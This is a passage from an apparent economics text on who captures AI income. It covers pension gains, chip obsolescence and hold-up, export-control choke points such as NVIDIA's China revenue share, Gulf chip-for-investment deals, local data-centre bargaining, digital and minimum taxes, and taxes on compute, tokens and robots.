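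Pensions spread ownership more widely, but how much they spread the gains depends on the kind of pension. A traditional pension pays a promised income based on salary and years of service. If the fund's AI shares double in value, retirees usually receive the same income, and the gain goes to the employer or taxpayers who guarantee the pension, because they can contribute less. With an individual retirement account, the saver keeps the gain, but higher earners usually have larger accounts.

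Suppose a bookkeeper on $60,000 has $50,000 in a retirement account. If an AI boom raises the account's value by 20%, the bookkeeper gains $10,000 once. A 10% pay cut costs $6,000 every year, so the gain covers less than two years of lost pay. Pension savers also rarely gain influence over the companies they own, since fund managers usually cast the votes.

### Capital that is hard to move

Owners of capital are vulnerable too, because they have tied up much of their money in chips that lose value quickly and buildings that can't be moved. Suppose a cloud company buys a processor for $40,000 and rents it out for $4 an hour. After $1 an hour in running costs, it earns $24,000 over a year of 8,000 working hours. Two years later, a new processor that does three times as much work rents for $6 an hour. Customers will now pay at most $2 an hour for the old one, which earns only $8,000 a year after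 running costs.

The company needs to make its money in the first two years, when the processor earns $48,000. If a dispute shuts the data centre for six months in the first year, the company loses $12,000 that it can't earn later, because the new processor still arrives on the same date. After two years, it has earned $4,000 less than it paid for the processor. Anyone who can stop the data centre, such as its technicians, its electricity supplier or the government, can therefore impose a large loss on the company by delaying its work.

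Other owners of capital can also exploit this weakness. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for one laboratory at an agreed rent of $100 million a year, and no other tenant would pay more than $40 million. Once the building is finished, the laboratory can demand a lower rent. A contract protects the developer only if the laboratory can afford to honour it. If the laboratory is losing money and might go bankrupt, the developer and its lenders may accept $70 million a year rather than lose the tenant.

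Data-centre developers lose far less if local opposition succeeds before they build than if it succeeds after the data centre has opened, because before building they can still look for another site or sell chips they have ordered. Lichtenberg cites a count by the research group Data Center Watch, which found that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

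## States that control chips, power and land

A government that controls something the AI industry needs, such as chips, refined metals or grid connections, can claim a share of AI income without owning an AI company. Political scientists have two older theories about when threats based on this control work. One covers goods and services that cross borders, and the other covers investments that can't be moved.

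### Choke points

Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global trade and communication tend to run through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their two cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send payment instructions. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pushed for, and Iran had great trouble getting paid for its oil.

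The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. In Farrell and Newman's other case, the internet, American agencies could read a great deal of traffic but had few legal means of shutting other countries out. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, so a state can benefit from a choke point without ever closing it.

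For AI, a choke point is a bottleneck that a government can close by law. Several governments have one.

| Input | Main supplier | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI processors | NVIDIA, United States | AMD and Google, also American; Huawei, China |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | Samsung, South Korea; Intel, United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | None |
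| Advanced memory | Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea | Micron, United States |
| Refined heavy rare earths | China | Small plants elsewhere |

The United States has some control over other rows of this table because its export law also covers many foreign products made with American tools or parts. TSMC makes NVIDIA's processors in Taiwan, but NVIDIA needs a licence from the US government to sell the best ones to China. ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands with light sources from San Diego, and the Dutch government has never let it ship the most advanced ones to China.

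A state that cuts off a supply that others depend on harms its target through delay, much as strikers do. But the target then has a reason to develop a substitute, so the threat usually weakens with use.

### The obsolescing bargain

States can also gain leverage after a company has invested, as the economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company considering a poor country can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes to attract it. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain that the first bargain favours the company, but power shifts to the host country once the company's assets are tied up there. The old terms become obsolete, and the host raises taxes or even takes over the mine. Chile bought 51% of El Teniente, a large American-owned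 copper mine, in 1967 and nationalised its big copper mines in 1971.

This is hold-up by a government, as in the earlier example of the host state that could cut off a data centre's power. In Vernon's theory, the host also learns. Chile had needed foreign engineers to open the mines, but by 1971 it had enough of its own to run them.

The theory that bargaining power shifts from foreign companies to host governments fits mining and oil better than manufacturing. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms that companies got, but in manufacturing it did not routinely shift to the host, as it did in mining and oil. A manufacturer can keep bringing new technology that the host wants, and a factory that depends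 on its parent company for parts and customers is worth little to a government that seizes it.

### The American share of NVIDIA's sales to China

In April 2025 the US government stopped NVIDIA from selling China its H20 processor, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In August the government agreed to let NVIDIA and its rival AMD resume such sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed NVIDIA to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%.

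| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 15% of revenue | 25% |
| Legal form | No published regulation by late August 2025 | Tariff on chips passing through the US |
| Sales to China | $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and little before |
| Money for the government | At most $7.5 million on that quarter's sales | Perhaps $600 million to $820 million |
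| What happened | Large orders never came | NVIDIA stopped shipping in November 2026 |

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of the House of Representatives on 1 December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50% of the company's China chip sales. Huang said he suggested 15% and accepted when Trump decided on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

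NVIDIA's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If the H200 is typical, each $100 of sales to China leaves $75 to divide, and a 25% fee gives the government a third of that, which is a bargaining weight of one third in the Nash formula. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang also said a 50% fee would have made it very hard to earn a profit. At NVIDIA's usual margin, that fee would still have left the company $25 of each $100, or about $17 after research, staff and other running costs. Huang's remark makes sense only if the H200 costs more than a quarter of its usual price to make, or sells for less in China.

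Both NVIDIA and the government could walk away without a large immediate loss. Sales to China were about 2% of NVIDIA's revenue in its best quarter for the H200, and other customers were short of chips. But Huang estimated the whole Chinese market at about $100 billion a year, so keeping access to it could be worth far more than one quarter's sales. The government would have lost only the fee, and many members of Congress wanted no sales at all because they thought the chips would help China's military.

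#### Is the fee legal?

The 15% share had little legal basis. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that sell sensitive technology to China.

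The H200 deal is more elaborate because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, incur a 25% tariff on arrival and then go on to China. The senior Democrats on Congress's two tax-writing committees call this an unconstitutional export tax (Taylor, 2026, *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*). Huang described the 25% to the House members as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology.

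In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it struck down a harbour charge on exported goods, because exporters paid in proportion to the value of their cargo, which had little to do with what the harbour services cost. A 25% charge on a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars looks much the same if the chip enters the country only to leave it again. The government can answer that this charge falls on imports. NVIDIA is the obvious plaintiff, but suing would put its licences at risk.

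#### What the government collected

Taylor found in customs statistics that tariffs on this class of chips totalled $955 million up to early November 2026. His estimate that NVIDIA accounts for $600 million to $820 million of that is plausible, since 25% of $2.4 billion is $600 million and NVIDIA had also sold a few H200s in the previous quarter. Taylor is a harsh critic of Trump, but the customs total is public. No department has published what it collected from the deal or how it valued the chips.

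The government could have received far more, over $4 billion, if Chinese companies had bought all the H200s licensed for them. The Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000, which would have brought in $17.4 billion at a hypothetical price of $30,000 each.

#### Beijing's veto

China's government held up most of those sales, first blocking imports of the H200 and then allowing them case by case. In July 2026 a US Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each is thought to have had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import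 licenses*). Hong Kong, the obvious place to put them, doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware).

China could refuse the H200 because it has an outside option in domestic chips, which already supply most of its market. They are worse than NVIDIA's, but every H200 that Beijing keeps out is an order for a Chinese chip maker, and these companies improve with practice. Political tension and growing competition had already limited NVIDIA's H20 sales to $50 million in the quarter that TrendForce covers.

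NVIDIA had to make the chips before it knew whether either government would allow the sales, and in the summer of 2026 it wrote off $400 million of surplus H200 stock.

The arrangement broke down in November. Kress, then acting chief executive, said on 17 November that NVIDIA had stopped shipping the chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The company also left Chinese data centres out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The US had issued new export rules the day before, and Huang had resigned the previous week (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Huang was chief executive again by the time he testified. The US has since tightened controls on data centres in third countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies,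 which closes off one way for those companies to use American chips without importing them.

### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, cheap energy and land, but no chips. In 2025 they offered to invest in the United States in return for permission to buy chips.

The United Arab Emirates promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In May the two governments announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. For each data centre that G42 built at home, it would build one in the United States. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion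 in the United States and later raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, ordered 18,000 chips as a first step.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department granted G42 and Humain licences for the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each, on condition that both met strict security and reporting rules. G42's allowance is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it was to get under the preliminary agreement. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power.

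American companies got their chips into the Emirates sooner. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips there and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

The Gulf states had a poor outside option. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. The United States had a good one, because American data centres would have bought any chips the Gulf didn't. This helps explain why the Gulf states had to promise so much and why Washington released the chips in small batches. A large shipment would have given away most of Washington's leverage at once, since chips are hard to take back once a customer is running them.

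The investment pledges are a weaker gain for the United States than they look. The Emirates' pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, and no court could enforce it. Some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway, because Gulf funds already found American companies and property attractive. But the Emirates have a reason to keep investing, since they will need new licences every time they want newer chips.

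### China's controls on rare earths and AI technology

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in cars, weapons, hard drives and the machines that make chips. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them.

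This disrupted American industry within weeks. Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. The United States spent only about $170 million on imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. A supplier can do great damage by withholding an input that buyers spend little on, as could the technicians whose wages were 2% of a plant's income.

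China obtained chips in return, among other things. When the US government let the H20 back into China that summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it was part of a trade deal over magnets. The US therefore received both rare earths from China and 15% of the revenue from NVIDIA in exchange for the same permission. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

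On 9 October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value, copying the way American export law covers foreign products. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. Three weeks later the two presidents met in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

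Hall and Milgrom's account of bargaining fits this episode well. Neither government seriously considered ending trade for good, and each gave way because the dispute was costing it money.

The United States is trying to improve its outside option by developing its own rare-earth supply, but this takes years. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price for ten years. The company's new magnet factory is due to open in 2028. Japan started earlier, after China held back shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010, and took about a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90% to 60%. A choke point in refining therefore lasts far longer than a strike, but it is not permanent.

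On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on AI technology in a draft list of 23 technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. An October report by AsiaOne says that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the rules for exporting open-source technology would be simpler.

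These controls would give China little leverage over foreign buyers, who can already download its open models and can buy better closed models from American companies. They would have more effect on Chinese laboratories, which could not freely move their best technology abroad, so Beijing could stop a valuable company from leaving before it had paid taxes or shared its methods at home. In Vernon's terms, export controls would make a very mobile laboratory less mobile.

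### Countries that buy, build or share compute

Most governments control no choke point in the AI supply chain and fear the ones that others control. Many now want sovereign compute, meaning data centres under their own legal control. They can buy capacity from foreign cloud companies, pay to build it at home, or share the cost with other countries.

India chose to subsidise domestic suppliers of computing power. Private companies own the processors, and the government pays part of the rent. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and set aside a little under half of it for compute. By late 2025 the programme offered start-ups and researchers about 38,000 processors at around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour, much less than commercial rates. The five largest American technology companies by capital spending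 may spend more than $800 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the programme's five-year budget in about 14 hours.

The programme makes AI research cheaper in India and would help the country cope if a foreign cloud company cut it off. For example, a country might lose $50 million a day if foreign suppliers withdrew their AI services. If it could run 80% of the essential work on its own machines, it would lose only $10 million a day and could hold out five times as long for the same total loss. But even when the machines are domestically owned, most of the processors come from American designers, so Washington could still refuse to license the next generation.

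European countries are trying to share the cost of a planned €30 billion or so of very large AI data centres, which the European Commission calls gigafactories, but most of the money is not yet in place, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). Buying jointly should get them better terms, because countries that bargain together can't undercut each other. But they also have to negotiate who gets the data centres and who pays.

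A middle power has more bargaining power if it makes something the AI supply chain needs. In October 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and to companies including Samsung, SK and Hyundai. South Korea could probably have bought chips anyway, but NVIDIA depends on Korean memory chips, which gave it a good reason not to serve South Korea last among its many customers.

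### Tax breaks, power bills and moratoria

American states and towns bargain over data centres with much less information than national governments have. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, and a town may not know which company it is dealing with. More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost it $928 million in the 2023 budget year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Each state fears that the project will go to a neighbour, so it is in the same position as the two identical countries in the Shapley example.

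In Louisiana, the host side made a large part of the sunk investment. Meta chose rural Richland Parish for one of its largest data centres, and the local utility, Entergy, asked to build three gas power plants to supply it for about $3.2 billion. The state's utility regulators approved the plants in August 2025. Meta agreed to pay for the power for 15 years and promised about 500 permanent jobs. The state had already passed a sales-tax exemption for such projects.

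Gas plants can run for 30 years or more. If Entergy spread the plants' cost evenly over 30 years and Meta left after 15, $1.6 billion would remain to be paid off, and Entergy's other customers could end up paying it. The loss could be much smaller if Entergy found other buyers for the electricity. Still, contrary to what Vernon's theory predicts, Meta will be able to threaten to leave when the contract ends, while Entergy will be unable to move its plants.

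In July 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Power lines last longer than that, but the rule gives companies a reason to reserve only the power they need.

Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, bargained by refusing. In September 2025 its board voted against rezoning land for a data centre of more than a gigawatt that the developer Related Digital planned for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The two sides settled within weeks, with the township letting the project go ahead and the developer agreeing to pay about $14 million, mostly for local fire services and farmland protection.

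The settlement was about 0.2% of the cost of a project worth at least $7 billion. The township's outside option was an expensive lawsuit. If it lost, it would have got the data centre without the money. But the developer also had a reason to settle. If the data centre would earn, say, $1 billion a year after running costs, each week of delay cost the developer about $19 million, more than the entire settlement. A richer township that could pay lawyers for a year might have got much more.

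Other places have temporarily stopped approving data centre projects. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. Ireland's grid operator effectively refused new connections around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the country's energy regulator began allowing them on condition that each new data centre provides its own power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, to match the demand it puts on the grid. Ireland could insist on this because many companies already had operations there and wanted to expand near them.

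### How long a data centre is a hostage

A mine stays valuable for decades, but a data centre's chips last only a few years, so the host state's leverage rises and falls with each generation of chips.

Suppose a building costs $300 million and lasts 20 years. A company fills it with $600 million of chips. After running costs, the chips earn $400 million in their first year, then $300 million, $200 million and $100 million, and are then worthless. The company could rent an equally good building elsewhere for $60 million over four years. Moving a new set of chips there two years after installation would cost $200 million in lost income, shipping and rent.

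| Moment | The most the host can demand |
|---|---|
| Before construction, with an equally good site elsewhere | Almost nothing |
| New chips installed, if they couldn't be moved | $1,000 million |
| New chips installed, if they can be moved | $200 million |
| Three years later | $100 million |
| Before the company buys the next set | $60 million |

The host can take $200 million soon after the chips arrive, but the company will then put its next set somewhere else. If the host takes no more than $60 million every four years, the company stays, and the host collects up to $300 million over 20 years, equal to the cost of the building. The building is the only asset that gives the host lasting leverage over the company. A patient government therefore has a reason to take the smaller amounts, while one that faces an election next year may prefer the $200 million.

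Companies can move computing work out of a country even faster than they can move chips. A cloud company with data centres in several countries can redirect a customer's request from one country to another in a fraction of a second, if it has spare machines there. Model training is even easier to move, because the distance between the computers and the users matters little. Some work has to stay, either because the law requires it, as with health or government data in many countries, or because users need very fast answers.

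The shortage of electricity currently weakens the companies' bargaining position. If no other site had power, the company in the example would have to give up the next set of chips, which would earn $1,000 million and cost $600 million. The host could then demand up to $400 million instead of $60 million. Hosts with spare power are in a strong position until others build enough power plants and lines, so a government that expects the shortage to end would do better to sign a long contract now than to wait for the company to become more dependent.

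A country that exports AI chips has leverage over data centres abroad because they need new chips every few years. The Emirates can close a data centre on their territory, but they can't replace its chips without American licences. Both governments can stop the business, and the American government has a new chance to do so each time the chips need replacing, without having spent anything on the site.

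### Governments and people with nothing to withhold

Countries that only buy AI services have the least leverage. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and no African country makes advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

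A buyer can still threaten to close its market. China did this with the H200, but it has a huge market and its own chip industry. If a country of 10 million people banned a foreign AI service, the supplier would lose perhaps a thousandth of its customers, while local firms would lose a tool that their competitors abroad still had. Some countries with little power as buyers have minerals that chip and battery makers need. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and suspended exports in 2025 to raise the price. That gives it a choke point, though cobalt matters more for batteries than for AI. Countries without a choke point could bargain together, but the oil exporters that did so in the 1970s had oil to withhold.

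People who live near a data centre have some bargaining power until the local government approves it and very little afterwards. Electricity customers in the rest of the state may pay for new power plants and lines without a vote on the project. The 500 permanent workers at Meta's Louisiana data centre are few compared with the 78,000 in Samsung's chip division, and Meta could shift some of their work to other sites if they went on strike.

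Workers whose jobs AI takes over usually live outside the states that control its chips, power and land. A clerk in Lisbon may lose work to a model that runs in Virginia on chips made in Taiwan with Korean memory. The American, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each stop that supply, but they don't answer to Portuguese voters. The Portuguese government can only restrict or tax the use of AI at home.

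## Taxing AI profits and taking public shares in AI companies

Governments that control no chips, power or land can still tax the income that AI earns, provided the income can't move abroad. Suppose investors can earn 8% a year after tax on data centres in many countries, and one country starts taking 20% of the return. A data centre there now has to earn 10% before tax, so investors build fewer of them until the rest can charge enough to earn that much. Investors still get 8% after tax, and the tax falls on people who can't leave, such as electricians who get less work and local customers who pay more.

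Income tied to one place is easier to tax. Norway takes 78% of the profits that oil companies make in its waters, and the companies stay because the oil is there. AI income is among the easiest to move. A laboratory can sell the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use it, which shifts profit there without moving staff or chips.

### Tax competition

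Small countries gain most from attracting profits like these. Suppose companies in a small country make $2 billion of profit, and a 25% tax raises $0.5 billion. If the country halves its rate to 12.5% and foreign companies respond by moving $10 billion of profit there, it collects $1.5 billion, three times as much. The countries that the profit leaves, which tax it at 25%, lose $2.5 billion in revenue. Governments together collect $1.5 billion less, and the companies keep that money.

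Ireland has done something similar for decades. In 2024 it collected about €28 billion in company tax, much of it from a few American companies. That figure excludes the back taxes the EU's highest court ordered Apple to pay. Larger countries have cut their rates partly in response. The average tax rate on company profits in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32% in 2000 to 24% in 2024.

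### Taxing where the customers are

A country can claim tax from a company if the company has its headquarters, operations or customers there. An AI company can move its headquarters and offices, but a Portuguese employer that buys AI to do clerical work will still be in Portugal. But tax treaties normally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, and an AI company can serve Portuguese customers from Virginia without one.

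Value added tax applies to the sale, wherever the seller is based, so it also covers AI companies abroad. European consumers already pay it on AI subscriptions. Businesses reclaim it, so it does not reduce the profit an AI company makes from selling to them.

Several countries levy digital services taxes, which take a percentage of a large foreign company's local revenue. France has charged 3% since 2019 and Britain 2% since 2020. The British tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25. Most of these taxes cover online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so unless governments extend them, they do not apply to most of what people and firms pay for AI models.

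A revenue tax takes the smallest share of profit from the companies with the highest profit margins. In its latest quarter NVIDIA kept about 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, so a 3% revenue tax would take less than 5% of its profit. The same tax would take 60% of the profit of a retailer that keeps 5 cents, and an AI laboratory that loses money would still owe it. Sellers also pass the tax on to customers. Google added a 2.5% surcharge to advertisements shown in Canada when Canada introduced its revenue tax.

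In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a better-designed alternative. The countries where the largest companies have customers would have shared the right to tax a quarter of those companies' profit above 10% of revenue. On NVIDIA's latest quarterly figures, that quarter share is about $16 billion of profit. A loss-making laboratory would have owed nothing. The plan needed a treaty that the United States would ratify, and it never took effect.

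### How Washington answered digital taxes

Canada's digital services tax charged large companies 3% of their revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million, backdated to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada withdrew it.

Canada gave way so fast because its exports to the United States were worth far more than the tax. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States roughly C$600 billion of goods a year, so a tariff that cut those earnings by a quarter of 1% would have cost the country about as much as the tax would have raised. The concession gained Canada little. Talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump still raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement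 from 25% to 35%.

Later that month Trump threatened to impose further tariffs on every country with a digital tax and to restrict exports of American chips to it. A government that wants to tax AI companies' sales therefore risks losing the chips it needs to use AI. India had already dropped its levy on online advertising in April 2025. Britain kept its tax in the trade deal it reached in May, and France, Italy and Spain also kept theirs.

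The threat has weakened somewhat since then. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. Another law still lets the president impose tariffs on countries that discriminate against American companies, but only after an investigation.

### The 15% minimum tax

The same countries also agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with revenue of at least €750 million a year. If a company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, it pays $5 million there and owes another $10 million. The low-tax country can collect that itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if the home country doesn't, the other countries where the company operates can. A low-tax country therefore loses nothing by collecting the extra tax, because companies would have to pay it somewhere anyway.

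Corporate groups with American parent companies are now exempt from the second and third steps. In the spring of 2025 Congress was considering a tax on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it judged unfair. In June the G7 governments agreed to the exemption, and Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026, for financial years starting in or after that month.

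A country can still charge an American group 15% on profit booked on its own soil, as Ireland does. But if a low-tax country stops doing so, only the United States can collect the missing tax. The American minimum tax on foreign profits is about 12.6% to 14%, and it applies to a company's average rate across all foreign countries. A company that pays 30% on $100 million in Germany and nothing on $100 million elsewhere has an average rate of 15%, so it owes nothing more. Tax havens can therefore once again gain by undercutting other countries, at least for American companies, which include NVIDIA, the biggest cloud companies and the leading closed-model laboratories.

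### When wages stop paying for the state

Most governments depend on tax revenue that AI could reduce. In the United States, about half of federal revenue comes from individual income tax and a third from payroll taxes on wages, while taxes on company profits bring in about a tenth.

The bookkeeping firm from the first section shows how tax revenue can fall even as income rises. Suppose the staff pay 30% of their wages in tax. Before AI, the government got $1.8 million from wages and $0.8 million from profit, or $2.6 million in total. With AI it gets $3.05 million. If AI later did all the work and the firm's whole $12 million became profit, the government would get only $2.4 million at the 20% profit rate, less than before AI, although the firm's income would be a fifth higher.

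Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood consider how governments should respond to this in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). In the first of their two stages, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on consumption could then become the main source of revenue, because people pay them whether their money comes from wages, dividends or old savings.

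Consumption taxes also do little to discourage saving. With a 20% tax added to prices, someone with $100 can buy $83.33 of goods now, or invest at 10% and buy $91.67 of goods next year, which is 10% more. A 20% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 8%. But the rich spend less of their income than the poor, so a flat consumption tax takes a smaller share of it. Governments can offset this by paying everyone an equal sum out of the revenue, or by charging higher rates to people who spend more.

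In the second stage, AI systems use much of the output themselves, for instance to build more computers. A tax on human consumption then misses most of the economy, so governments have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

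Suppose AI systems control machines worth $100 billion, and that value would grow by 20% a year without tax. A yearly levy of 10% of the machines' value raises $10 billion in the first year, and a 2% levy raises $2 billion. But the value grows faster under the 2% levy, which raises more from about the twenty-third year on. After 30 years, the 2% levy raises $287 billion a year and the 10% levy raises $174 billion. This assumes that people can still enforce the levy by then.

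### Redistribution at three levels of automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a broader range of policies. In its model, production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions, which people or AI can give. The paper considers three scenarios, in which AI remains a tool, takes over some essential tasks completely, or takes over all of them.

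In the first two scenarios people stay scarce, so in the long run labour keeps a large share of income and the share going to AI software shrinks towards zero. Inequality rises and then falls back, with the rise lasting longer in the second scenario. In the third scenario nearly all income goes to physical capital. The owners of AI software do well at first but lose out later, because software can run on every available machine and the machines become the bottleneck.

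Growiec and colleagues then examine how each policy affects the distribution of ownership and after-tax income. They assume that governments pay out the revenue equally as a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives each person a claim on companies' income, but people can't sell their claims.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income in the long run |
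|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including compute | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build compute or robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use (tokens) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The ranking is the same whether AI automates some essential tasks or all of them, but it matters much more in the third scenario, where nearly all income comes from capital.

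If an owner receives $100,000 in profits and a worker $20,000 in wages, a 30% tax on profits, shared equally, leaves them with $85,000 and $35,000. Giving 30% of the shares to a fund that the two own equally produces the same incomes. Under the tax, however, the owner keeps all the shares, and so has the means and a reason to lobby for a lower rate or to hide profits. Growiec and colleagues offer this last point as speculation, but it is a strong argument for universal basic capital.

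The result on tokens depends on AI software becoming cheap, as it does when labs compete. A single supplier could keep charging far more than its costs, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model, and a tax on AI use could raise revenue from its large profits for as long as the monopoly lasted. The model behind the token result also doesn't estimate how large the effects are or how much high taxes would reduce investment. Its measure of inequality can mislead too, because if foreigners own a country's capital, inequality among residents falls while they get poorer.

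### Who bears taxes on profit, compute, tokens and robots

A tax on profit falls mainly on owners if the profit is rent. An AI company that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to change it when the government takes a quarter of the profit, since any other price would leave it with less. Companies can avoid the tax by shifting profits abroad or by investing. American companies can deduct the cost of new equipment immediately, so a company that earns $40 billion and spends $40 billion on chips may have no taxable profit that year. The government collects more tax later if the chips turn out to be profitable.

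Who pays a compute tax depends on whether chips are scarce. In the earlier memory example, AI companies would pay up to $100 a unit during the shortage. If the government taxed each unit $5, buyers would still pay no more than $100, so the makers would receive $95. Once new factories had pushed the price down to the $10 cost, the makers could not absorb the tax and buyers would pay $15. Companies can move data centres abroad to avoid the tax, but chips are easy to count because so few companies make them.

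Compute taxes can also raise pay, because they lift the ceiling that compute costs set on wages. A 25% tax would raise the bookkeeper's ceiling from $2 an hour to $2.50, but it wouldn't help her if clients could buy the same work done on untaxed chips in another country.

A token tax charges for each unit of text that a model processes, but buyers can avoid it by running open models on their own machines. In the earlier example, a buyer who could use an open model instead would pay a laboratory at most $3 for a task. If the government taxes only commercial AI services, at 50 cents a task, the laboratory still can't charge more than $3 including tax, so it bears the tax. If the tax also covers buyers who run open models themselves, the laboratory can raise its price to $3.50 and the buyer bears the tax.

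Falling prices are another difficulty for a tax on tokens. When OpenAI's price per million tokens fell from $10 to $1.25, the revenue from a 10% tax would have fallen from $1 to 12.5 cents per million tokens, while a fixed tax of $1 would have risen from 10% of the price to 80%.

Robot taxes can prevent automation that wastes resources. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, a tax of $7 an hour, equal to the worker's rent, would raise the cost of the wasteful $24 machine to $31. The firm would then keep the worker, whose wage is $27. An $18 machine would cost $25 with the tax, so the firm would still install it, which is also the better result for the economy. But the right tax differs from job to job, and a tax office can't easily measure rent.

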